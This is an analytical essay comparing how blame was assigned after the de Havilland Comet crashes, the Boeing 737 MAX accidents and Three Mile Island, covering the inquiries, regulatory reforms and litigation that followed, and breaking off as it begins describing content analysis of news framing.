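The Comet's passenger windows were rectangles with rounded corners. Yoke Peter first fractured in the roof rather than at a passenger window, at one of two small windows that covered the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation aid. Cohen thought the fracture probably began at the bolt hole near a corner of the rear one. In the popular version of the story, square passenger windows destroyed the Comet, and UNC Charlotte's *Comet Jet Aircraft Crashes*, a teaching page for engineering students, is one of many places that describe the windows as square.

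His diagnosis also covered more than the shape of the windows. The stress in the skin around all the cabin's openings was too high for a long life, which left no margin for the small flaws every aircraft has, such as one at the edge of a bolt hole. De Havilland proposed thicker metal for the whole pressure cabin as well as redesigned windows.

The popular account is partly right, because corners do concentrate stress. Farnborough's engineers estimated the stress at the edge of Yoke Uncle's window at 43,000 pounds per square inch, about two-thirds of the metal's breaking strength. A later fatigue test on another Comet, described in a report the FAA (2022) has republished, produced cracks at the corners of nine windows and two escape hatches, but none at the roof hatches where Yoke Peter had failed. The passenger windows were a weakness, and one might well have failed first on another aircraft.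 But the popular account also implies that the designers' choice of shape was a blunder any competent engineer would have spotted, and Cohen concluded nearly the opposite.

### No blame

Ministers wanted a Lord of Appeal, one of the country's most senior judges, to preside because of the inquiries' "great importance" (Hansard, 1954). Cohen sat with three technical assessors for 22 days in October and November 1954. Sir Lionel Heald opened for the Crown by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, whose hero predicts that an airliner will crash from metal fatigue (Time, *The Fate of Yoke Peter*). The commentary to a cinema newsreel also presented the investigation as a detective story, calling the tank test one of the most remarkable feats of "scientific detection" ever achieved (Learning on Screen, 1954).

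One question before the court was whether anyone's negligence had caused the accident, and Cohen answered that it had not. De Havilland had designed the cabin for two and a half times its working pressure when the rules required twice, and had tested it to twice that pressure when the rules required one and a third. Most experts, including the regulator, believed that a cabin that passed such a test would not fail from fatigue in service. In Deborah Stone's terms, this was an inadvertent causal story without carelessness, since the engineers had followed good practice that turned out to be wrong.

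That verdict seems fair for the original design, finished by 1952, but generous for the 1953 test. By then the Air Registration Board had proposed that makers pressurise cabins 15,000 times at more than working pressure, whereas de Havilland ran its test at roughly working pressure. The company's chief structural engineer also admitted he had known that the earlier overload might prolong the section's life. He had judged the margin wide enough, and Cohen thought this reasonable "in the then state of knowledge". But when Walker was asked for the maximum safe life of a Comet fuselage, he replied, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all," according to The Press' *Comet Inquiry* (1954).

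Cohen wanted the Comet to fly again. In his covering letter he praised all the parties for suggestions that would return a redesigned aircraft to the air with "benefit to the nation". When he discussed manufacturing cracks, he wrote that it was important to allay groundless fears. De Havilland accepted Farnborough's explanation, and newspaper coverage was similarly reassuring. *Return of Comets* (1954), in The Press, quoted an expert who was "sure fatigue can be cured".

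The Comet inquiry also considered who should control a manufacturer's inspectors, an issue familiar from the 737 MAX. British manufacturers employed their own inspectors, whom the Air Registration Board supervised. Cohen rejected a suggestion that these inspectors answer to the board instead, as he rejected a second set of inspectors, on the ground that a manufacturer must be responsible for its own product. He called the existing system "essentially satisfactory". He may have been right about the Comet, since nobody had found a fault in the inspection that contributed to the crash.

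### New rules and a lost market

The Air Registration Board decided to require at least two airframes of each new pressurised type for testing, one for strength and one for fatigue. A British rule of July 1956 dealt directly with de Havilland's mistake by requiring repeated loading of a complete cabin not already used for strength tests.

Engineers also changed how they thought about cracks. De Havilland had used what the FAA's reviewers call safe-life design, in which a maker works out how long a part will last and replaces it before then. The target for the Comet was 10,000 flights. Boeing and others used fail-safe design, in which engineers assume that parts will crack and arrange the structure so that neighbouring parts carry the load and stop the crack from spreading. This works only if somebody finds the crack. In 1977 a Boeing 707 crashed in Zambia after a crack in its tail went unnoticed,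 and the following year American regulators adopted damage tolerance, under which a maker must show that inspectors will catch a crack before it becomes dangerous.

De Havilland redesigned the Comet but still lost the market. The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* describes the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8 as already dominant when the Comet 4 appeared. They did lead in orders, though the DC-8 did not enter service until 1959. The accidents probably explain less of de Havilland's loss than the usual account suggests. Boeing committed to its jet prototype in 1952, two years before the Comet was grounded, and the 707 could carry roughly twice as many passengers as the Comet 4. Without the crashes, de Havilland would have sold more Comets in the mid-1950s, but it would still have faced a larger competing aircraft in 1958.

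### What MCAS did

Boeing designed the original 737 in the 1960s. For the MAX it fitted larger engines, which had to sit higher and further forward. In some steep manoeuvres the engine casings produced extra lift ahead of the wing, which tended to raise the nose and made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added the MCAS software to correct this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

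The first version of MCAS activated only when it detected both a high nose angle and the strong forces of a tight turn, and it could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing found that the controls were also too light at low speed, so its engineers extended the software to low speeds. They dropped the force requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. If the pilots corrected the tilt, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. After these changes, one faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

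On both fatal 737 MAX flights, the software did what its designers had specified. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on lessons from industrial disasters, that accidents can happen when every component meets its specification. A sensor did fail, but one failed sensor should not crash an airliner. The article also reports that Boeing offered regulators the system's good record on a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence of safety. The tanker's version, unlike the 737 MAX's, compared two sensors.

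### Pilots and foreign airlines

The first public explanation, that the crew had mishandled a familiar emergency, returned in a broader form after the Ethiopian crash. At a hearing in May 2019, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. The Ethiopian first officer had 361 hours of flying experience, while American airlines normally require 1,500.

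Indonesia's investigators gave this explanation some support in their final report of October 2019. They listed nine contributing factors, several of which involved the airline or its crew. Lion Air had fitted a sensor whose reading was wrong by 21 degrees, and its mechanics could not show that they had tested it. The first officer had struggled to find the right checklist. But the list also included Boeing's reliance on one sensor, its assumptions about how pilots would react and its silence about MCAS.

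The evidence from the Ethiopian crash did more to weaken the pilot-error framing. The crew cut electrical power to the stabilizer, as Boeing had instructed in its bulletin, but the aircraft was by then flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In December 2022 Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. American and French investigators agreed about MCAS but objected that the Ethiopians had said too little about the crew, who had let the speed build up by leaving the engines at take-off power. The Americans also thought that a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane, while the Ethiopians blamed an electrical defect from manufacture. Each country's investigators were easier on their own side, so accident reports are best read together with the comments that other governments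 attach to them.

A message from Boeing's files undermines the framing of foreign airlines. When Lion Air considered simulator training for its MAX pilots in 2017, a Boeing pilot who was trying to talk customers out of such training called the airline's people idiots in the message.

### One sensor

The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed. The warning did not work on most aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional display that few airlines had bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017, put off the repair for about three years and told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

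In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not repaired. The agency nevertheless continued to rely on its directive to pilots. British officials had returned the Comet to service in 1954 because they could not find a cause, whereas the FAA knew the cause but underestimated how soon it would lead to another fatal crash. After the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, regulators in China and Europe grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

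The FAA then asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to review the certification. This Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not assessed MCAS as a complete system in the documents it submitted. Different documents covered different parts, and Boeing had not updated all of them when it made the software more powerful. The reviewers thought FAA staff might have asked harder questions about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor if they had seen a description of the whole system.

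### Concealment and commercial pressure

In an eighteen-month investigation, the House committee's Democratic staff collected some 600,000 pages of documents, which showed that Boeing had a motive for keeping quiet about MCAS. Boeing had launched the MAX in 2011, after Airbus began selling a more efficient version of its competing A320. It promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would need no simulator training, and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft if it broke that promise. Notes from a 2013 meeting record a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might mean more certification work and training. In 2016 Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed.

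The staff also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. He described the result as catastrophic. Boeing kept its four-second assumption and did not tell the FAA about the test.

These documents are strong evidence that Boeing employees hid MCAS to save money on training, but weaker evidence that anyone knew it could bring down an aircraft, and several messages suggest that they did not. In November 2016 Forkner learned from a simulator session that the software now worked at low speed, and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure caused Boeing to suppress safety work, which slightly overstates the evidence. The files show both pressure and omissions, but only occasionally an employee connecting the two.

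### Delegated certification

According to the committee's staff, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in the delegated unit. Several employees with delegated authority knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. The staff did not show that anyone had told them to hide it, and no rule required them to report it. That arguably reflects worse on the system than misconduct would have.

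Republicans on the committee did not sign the report. Graves argued that the system of delegation needed improvement but was not broken, and aviation's long safety record supported his view. Congress itself had encouraged more delegation in an act that President Trump signed on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

Within months of the House report, the two parties nevertheless agreed on the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Congress kept delegated certification but tightened it. The FAA must now individually approve the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and the manufacturer may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command, and a person who knowingly hides safety-critical information can face criminal charges. The FAA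 may not delegate decisions about a critical new design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The reform was broadly similar to the one that followed the Comet, since it corrected the certification process and kept manufacturers involved in it.

One clause of the law gave Boeing two years to certify its two remaining MAX models, after which any new airliner would need a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. Boeing missed the deadline, and in December 2022 Congress exempted the two models on condition that Boeing give every MAX an additional source of nose-angle data and let pilots silence false stall warnings. The exemption was defensible, because pilots who switch between versions of the 737 may be safer with matching cockpits. But the same kind of argument, for keeping the versions alike and training costs low, had led to MCAS.

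### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The crew landed safely, and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair rivets and had closed it without its four bolts. Nobody had recorded the job, so no inspector knew to check it. In June 2025 the board found that the probable cause was Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and named the FAA's ineffective supervision as a contributing factor.

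The incident is an imperfect test of the 2020 act, because most of the new duties concern aircraft design and the door plug's design was sound. But lawmakers had also hoped to change Boeing's habits more widely, and the evidence on that was discouraging. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and its workforce had very different views of the company's safety culture, and that some employees still feared retaliation for speaking up. The FAA responded to the incident more forcefully than it had in 2018. It grounded 171 aircraft within a day and capped MAX production at 38 a month, a limit it raised to 42 in October 2025.

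Lawsuits over the blowout are still going on. A Washington state court appointed a retired judge to oversee the exchange of evidence in more than a dozen passengers' lawsuits, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*. Shareholders also sued, claiming that Boeing had put profit before safety and overstated its commitment to safe aircraft, but an appeals court ruled in July that they could not sue as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

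### Prosecutors and juries

The $2.5 billion settlement of January 2021 was a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors filed the fraud charge but promised to drop it after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. In the agreed statement of facts, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. Prosecutors added that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. This framing was much narrower than that of the House staff, who had described production pressure and a culture of concealment across the company.

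Forkner was the only person prosecutors tried. His lawyers argued that engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS and that Boeing and the government had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. Boeing had already paid to settle a case about deceit by two employees. The only jury to hear about that deceit was unconvinced, although its verdict does not show that Boeing was candid.

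The door plug blowout, two days before the three-year agreement ended, led prosecutors to reopen the case against Boeing. In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that the company had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, mainly because it gave the court too little say over the independent monitor who would watch the company and told the government to consider diversity in choosing one. Under a new administration, prosecutors agreed in 2025 to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in further penalties, compensation and safety spending, without a guilty plea or an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, writing that he did not think the deal served the public interest but that he had no authority to refuse it.

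In the civil cases, Boeing accepted sole liability in November 2021 for compensating the families of victims of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and agreed that the pilots and the airline were not at fault. In return, the families gave up punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, so trials would decide only the size of the loss. Boeing settled nearly all the claims on undisclosed terms. The first jury to decide one awarded about $28 million in November 2025 to the family of Shikha Garg, a consultant with the United Nations. A second Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million in May 2026 to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. The third awarded $29 million in August to the family of Mick Ryan, an engineer with the World Food Programme, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026).

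### What blame changed

The different faults explain much of the difference between the verdicts. Few engineers in 1950 knew that a pressure cabin could wear out so quickly, while every aircraft designer in 2016 knew not to let one sensor control something dangerous. The evidence also differed. Cohen relied on wreckage, tests, calculations and the testimony of engineers who were trying to save their aircraft. The House staff had subpoenas and could read messages that Boeing employees had expected to stay private. A committee that read de Havilland's letters about the 1953 test might have written a less forgiving report, or might have found nothing damaging. National pride is a weaker explanation, because Boeing matters at least as much to the United States as de Havilland did to Britain.

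The lack of blame in 1954 probably helped engineers to learn. De Havilland repaired the split cabin so that Farnborough could test it again, disclosed its calculations and accepted a finding that its own tests had misled it. This produced technical rules that other manufacturers could use. Cohen learned much less about the organisation behind the design. He treated the company's confidence as a reasonable error and did not ask whether engineers at a firm trying to protect its lead were inclined to trust reassuring results.

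Investigators of the MAX learned about the organisation but lost some cooperation in doing so. Once prosecutors were involved, Forkner refused to hand over documents, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. But a no-blame investigation would probably not have obtained the documents that gave legislators their most useful lesson, which was that employees who worked for the regulator had no duty to report a frightening test. The engineering lesson did not depend on assigning blame, since the Indonesian investigators had already criticised the reliance on a single sensor.

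Compensation depended heavily on blame. The Warsaw Convention, which governed international flights in 1954, limited an airline's liability to about £3,000 for each passenger unless the airline had committed wilful misconduct. Cohen recorded that nobody had suggested a wilful risk, and he cleared every party of negligence, which would also have made a claim against de Havilland difficult. The families' share of Boeing's 2021 settlement was roughly $1.4 million for each person who died, and the jury awards were about 20 to 35 times that.

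Many of the families wanted more than compensation. Naoise Connolly Ryan, Mick Ryan's widow, wanted a jury to hold Boeing accountable and would not take money from the company directly, her lawyer said. Finn (2026) reported in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated* that at the trial she heard Boeing accept full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time.

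A barrister represented the estates of eight Comet passengers at Cohen's inquiry. The Boeing families had to fight to be heard, as American prosecutors settled with the company in 2021 without consulting them. O'Connor ruled in 2022 that the dead were victims of Boeing's crime and that the government had violated the families' legal rights, but in 2023 he decided that he had no power to give them a remedy.

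## Three Mile Island: the official record and the rules that followed

Nobody died at Three Mile Island, so there was no dead crew to blame and no bereaved families went to court. The accident left a frightened population and a wrecked reactor that nobody could look inside for three years, and the regulator, the NRC, had made some of the worst mistakes of the week. The NRC investigated the accident three times, and a presidential commission, the state of Pennsylvania and committees of Congress also investigated it. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), by the NRC's own historian, draws on the files of these investigations and is the fullest account. The NRC placed no restrictions on him, and the book covers criticism of the agency at length.

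### The accident and the five days after it

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so water must keep flowing over it. When the relief valve at the top of the reactor's cooling system stuck open, that water began escaping as steam. A control-room light misled the operators because it showed only that the valve had received the electrical signal to close, not whether it had closed.

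The operators also had no gauge for the water level around the fuel. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the reactor's pressure. Steam was escaping through the top of that tank, which made its level rise while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The leak continued for more than two hours before somebody closed a backup valve.

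For the next five days, officials contradicted each other and sometimes themselves. On Wednesday, the lieutenant governor, William Scranton, passed on the company's assurance that everything was under control, but a few hours later he told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe. On Thursday, an NRC official announced that the danger to people off the site had passed. On Friday, a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a vent at the plant. NRC staff at headquarters mistook this for an off-site reading and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh first asked everyone within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. By a later estimate, about 144,000 people left, most of them not in the groups he had named.

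The hydrogen bubble caused the worst fright. Steam had reacted with the hot metal around the fuel and produced hydrogen, which collected at the top of the reactor vessel. NRC experts feared that radiation was also splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the bubble would soon contain enough oxygen to explode. On Saturday evening the Associated Press reported that this could happen within days. The experts were wrong, because the water held so much hydrogen that any oxygen would have recombined with it at once. They worked this out on Sunday, the day President Carter toured the plant. On Monday the NRC announced that the bubble was shrinking, but it did not tell the public that the danger had never existed.

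The mistake also persisted inside the government. On Tuesday the federal health secretary, Joseph Califano, urged the state to hand out potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. Walker found that Califano's advice was based at least partly on outdated information about the bubble. State officials refused because measured iodine was far below the level at which the drug was recommended, and they expected handing it out to cause panic. More than 230,000 bottles stayed in a warehouse until the Food and Drug Administration shipped them to Arkansas.

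### A problem of people

Carter appointed twelve people under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and gave them six months. The White House deliberately left out anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power.

The commissioners could easily have blamed the operators, as Boeing's defenders later blamed pilots. In July 1979, the NRC's inspection office attributed the accident largely to operator error and cited Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, for 148 violations. The fine was $155,000, the most the law allowed.

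Kemeny's commission, which reported on 30 October 1979, agreed that the operators had turned a small fault into a large accident, but asked why they had. It found their training "shallow". More than a hundred alarms had gone off with nothing to show which ones mattered. The reactor's maker, Babcock and Wilcox, and the NRC had also ignored two warnings. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of the same make, and an operator had closed the backup valve in time. That year the engineer Carlyle Michelson had written a report explaining how the pressurizer could mislead a crew as it did at Three Mile Island. Neither warning reached the operators there.

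The commission concluded that the "basic problems are people-related", and it meant managers and regulators as much as operators. In Deborah Stone's terms, this was an inadvertent causal story, which attributed the accident to carelessness across the industry. The most serious fault was a "mindset" in which everyone worried about the safety of equipment and neglected the people running it.

The line between people and equipment was less clear than that conclusion suggests. The commission counted a misleading light and a missing water gauge as human problems because of their effect on the operators. If the equipment was basically sound and the people were at fault, the natural remedy was to train, manage and regulate them better. A critic who thought reactors too complicated for any crew would have taken the same facts as a reason to abandon them.

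The commissioners came closer to that view than their report suggests. They debated a moratorium on permits for new reactors, but it narrowly failed to win a majority. The campaigner Ralph Nader complained that the report had "no teeth". Kemeny later said, in remarks published by MIT Technology Review, that he had begun with no opinion on nuclear power and that the commission had found no problem "that was not curable". The commission did not know the extent of the damage to the reactor. In 1979 the NRC thought little or no fuel had melted. Engineers lowered a camera into the reactor in 1982 and saw rubble, and by the late 1980s they had established that about half the core had melted.

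### What the government did with the advice

The commission made 44 recommendations. Carter's staff endorsed 38 of them and argued over the rest, explaining why in unusually frank memos that Walker read in the Carter archive. They wanted nuclear power for its contribution to energy supply while oil prices were rising. They also worried that Senator Edward Kennedy or Governor Jerry Brown would use opposition to it against Carter in the 1980 election. In December 1979 Carter called nuclear power "an energy source of last resort" and said the country could not afford to abandon it. He removed Joseph Hendrie as chairman of the NRC.

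In May 1980 the NRC published an Action Plan that combined its own proposals with those of the presidential commission. By November it had told reactor owners which items they had to carry out.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Gauges for coolant level and valve position | The NRC required them |
| Better training, with more use of simulators | The NRC tightened its examinations at once, but later left the accreditation of training to the industry |
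| Emergency plans as a condition of a licence | The NRC adopted a rule in August 1980 and relaxed it in 1987 |
| Numerical goals for an acceptable level of risk | The NRC argued over them until 1986 |
| One administrator in place of five commissioners | Carter refused, and strengthened the chairman's powers instead |
| Moratorium on construction permits | The commission did not recommend it; the NRC paused licensing until 1980 |

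The proposal for a single administrator had strong support among investigators. Mitchell Rogovin, a lawyer the NRC hired to lead its largest inquiry, backed it and wrote that the agency was "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". Carter's advisers replied that a single administrator would make decisions more political and that key members of Congress did not want the change.

The rule on emergency plans had the most dramatic result. The industry had warned that local governments could block a reactor by refusing to plan for an accident. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that people could not safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and it refused to take part in planning. In 1987 the NRC changed the rule so that it could accept a plan by the utility alone. It licensed Shoreham in 1989, but by then the utility had agreed with New York State to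 close the plant, which never went into commercial operation.

### An inspectorate that the industry pays for

Utility executives concluded from the accident that a badly run reactor anywhere could ruin them all. Within two weeks they formed a committee, and in January 1980 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities funded with $11 million a year. They also wanted to keep the NRC from judging managers.

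INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of its members are engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. They watch operators at work, review maintenance, training and management, and grade the plant. INPO cannot fine anyone or revoke a licence, but chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, a method one scholar called "management by embarrassment". The insurer that the utilities jointly own also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The NRC reinforces both kinds of pressure because it can shut a plant down.

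Oversight by the NRC and INPO worked at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where operators were found in 1987 to be routinely sleeping on duty. The NRC closed the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the utility's directors until they replaced its top executives, which a government inspector would have had trouble demanding.

Many in the industry consider INPO the most effective part of the reform, but it has the thinnest public record. INPO does not publish its evaluations, arguing that managers are more candid in private. When a group founded by Nader sought INPO's reports on safety incidents from the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

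### Did the reforms work?

American reactors ran better after the reforms. They produced power 50 to 60 percent of the time in the 1970s and about 70 percent a decade later, and from the mid-1980s they had fewer emergency shutdowns and exposed workers to less radiation. Walker credits the reforms, and he is probably right about much of the improvement. But the official record does not show how much, because every American plant came under the new rules and joined INPO at about the same time, leaving no unreformed plants for comparison. Operators were also gaining experience and would have improved somewhat without the reforms.

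The records are better on what officials decided and why, including reasons they preferred to keep private, and on which ideas they had already considered. Much of the reform credited to the accident predated it, as with the American drug law of 1962 and the event credited for that. The NRC, for example, created its resident inspector programme in 1977 and expanded it after the accident. It now posts at least two inspectors to each plant.

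The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives a less favorable account of later decades. It describes Republicans in Congress threatening the NRC's budget in the 1990s and points to the fall in violations and fines that followed. That fall could also mean that plants had improved, but a 2002 case at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning went unheeded in 1977, supports the suspicion that enforcement had weakened. Workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the owner wait until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced that decision.

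### What the courts would consider

Kemeny's commission thought the accident's most serious health effect was mental stress, which it expected to be short-lived. The courts then had to decide whether regulators were legally required to consider that kind of harm.

Unit 1, the undamaged reactor, was shut for refuelling when the accident happened, and the NRC ordered it to stay shut. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), argued that the agency must weigh the distress that a restart would cause. A federal appeals court agreed in January 1982. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Metropolitan Edison v. PANE* on 19 April 1983. Justice William Rehnquist accepted that fear can damage health. But PANE had sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the effects of changes to the physical environment, and he held that the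 risk of an accident is not such a change. Otherwise, he added, agencies would have to spend heavily on psychiatric expertise, and opponents of almost any policy could demand a study of their own distress.

That is a sensible reading of the statute. It also meant that when the regulator decided whether to restart the plant, it could leave out the harm the presidential commission considered most serious.

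Residents had more success with claims for economic losses than with health claims. In 1981 the company's insurers settled a class action for $25 million. Of this, $20 million covered the losses of people and businesses within 25 miles of the plant, and $5 million went into a Public Health Fund for research on the effects of radiation.

In 1990 Maureen Hatch and other epidemiologists at Columbia University, with money from the fund, found no convincing evidence that the releases had affected cancer rates. Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed the same data in 1997 and concluded that radiation had raised the rates of leukaemia and lung cancer. They argued that the fund had restricted the earlier study and that Hatch's team had assumed the doses were too low to matter. The team rejected both charges. The most useful later evidence comes from Evelyn Talbott's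 group at the University of Pittsburgh, which followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and found almost no difference between expected and observed cancer deaths through 1998.

About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on the accident. Judge Sylvia Rambo excluded much of their expert evidence as unreliable, and in June 1996 she dismissed the claims, citing a "paucity of proof" after nearly two decades. In 1999 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of ten test cases but ruled that the other claimants should have a chance to present their own evidence. Those claims also failed, and none reached a jury. The rulings are fair given the evidence, which points to very low doses, but a finding that the claims lacked proof does not show that the accident made nobody ill.

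### Unit 1

In August 1979, the NRC set up a board to hold hearings on whether Unit 1 could run safely, according to *tmi chronology*, compiled by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Most of the issues concerned the management, finances and technical resources of the owner, General Public Utilities. This followed from the way Kemeny's commission had defined the problem. Nothing was wrong with the reactor, so the dispute was over whether the company had become trustworthy.

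Evidence of dishonesty at Metropolitan Edison emerged in the years after the accident. In 1981 two shift supervisors cheated in their licensing examinations, and investigators found more cheating going back to August 1979, five months after the accident. In 1983 a grand jury indicted the company for falsifying the results of leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident. It pleaded guilty to one count and no contest to six. A congressional adviser had separately accused the company of hiding the severity of the accident on its first day, but Rogovin's team did not think the evidence supported this.

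The company replaced its senior managers, and its chairman told the NRC, "We have been humbled." On 29 May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one for a restart, over the objections of Governor Thornburgh. James Asselstine, the dissenter, doubted the company's integrity. Unit 1 began running again that October, after the Supreme Court declined to delay the restart further, and about fifty people came to protest.

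After its restart, Unit 1 ran for 34 years and closed on 20 September 2019, fifteen years before its licence expired. Pennsylvania's shale gas had made electricity so cheap that the plant had failed to win a contract in the regional power auctions since 2014, as Pell, Hearty and Allard (2022) explain in *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* A bill to pay nuclear plants about $500 million a year for their carbon-free power never reached a vote. The gas industry, some environmental groups and consumer advocates opposed it, and the American Petroleum Institute paid for a campaign against a "nuke bailout". The accident played little part in the debate, and Pell and colleagues found local people largely indifferent.

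Five years later, electricity prices favoured reopening the plant. In September 2024 the owner, Constellation, agreed to sell Microsoft the plant's output for twenty years, to match the electricity used by Microsoft's data centres. Constellation plans to spend $1.6 billion on the restart and has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center. In July 2026 NRC officials told a public meeting that the plant was on course to produce power by the middle of 2027, though some residents there were still worried, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027 restart* (2026). Constellation's own target is the end of 2027, according to Acharya (2026) in *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*.

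In September the NRC and the Energy Department found that the restart would not significantly affect the environment, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Under the 1983 ruling, their staff did not have to consider whether the neighbours were afraid. Constellation still needed the NRC's permission to run the reactor.

### A regulator accused of caution

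American companies are trying to revive three closed nuclear plants, including Crane, an effort the Associated Press calls unprecedented in *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants* (2026). Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, treats the restarts as a lesson in regulatory speed. The restarts are weak evidence about new reactors, since all three plants had already run for decades under NRC licences.

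Rules for new reactors are changing as well. In June 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. It cut the fees for reviewing advanced designs and told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. President Trump went much further in an executive order of May 2025. He gave the NRC at most eighteen months to decide on an application for a new reactor and ordered it to rewrite its regulations, with final versions due in November 2026. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, which underlies the estimate of one extra cancer death from Three Mile Island. The following month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

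Kemeny's commission faulted the NRC for sometimes putting the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Trump criticized the agency for protecting Americans from remote risks at too high a cost, and dated the decline in reactor building from 1978, the year before the accident. Orders were already falling by then, so the date is fair, but it also makes the decline harder to blame on the rules that came after 1979.

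No American power reactor has had an accident as serious since. Supporters of the new policy take this as a sign that the plants are safe enough for lighter regulation, while opponents credit the regulation. The supporters have a point about new designs, some of which need no pumps to keep the fuel cool and may not need rules written for older reactors. The opponents have the stronger case on plants already running. The stuck valve in 1977 and the corroded lid in 2002 were both at Davis-Besse, and each time the NRC had the information it needed but was slow to act on it.

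## Counting frames in the news

Few Americans read the Kemeny commission's report on Three Mile Island. Most of what they knew about the accident came from television, newspapers and magazines. Researchers study this coverage through content analysis, in which they count frames by fixed rules.

### How the counting works

Suppose a researcher wanted to know how newspapers explained the Lion Air crash. She would define a population, such as every article about the 737 MAX that ten named papers published between that crash and the Ethiopian one, and draw a random sample if there were thousands. She would then write a codebook with a yes-or-no question for each explanation, such as whether the article attributed the crash to the crew and whether it attributed it to the software. One article could contain several frames. The dates would matter as much as the questions, because a sample that stopped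 before the Ethiopian crash would probably contain more about pilot error than one that ran for another year.

Two coders then read some of the same articles without conferring, and the researcher compares their answers. Simple percentages are misleading here when a frame is rare. If two coders each ticked a box at random for 5 percent of the articles, they would still agree about nine times in ten, almost always that the frame was absent. Many researchers therefore report Krippendorff's alpha:

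alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the coders agreed no more than they would by chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. A high score shows only that the coders applied the rules the same way, and the rules may still be bad.

### Seven frames for nuclear power

The best-known study of this kind is *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani. They examined American television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns. They concentrated on periods when events had put nuclear power in the news, from the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 to the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

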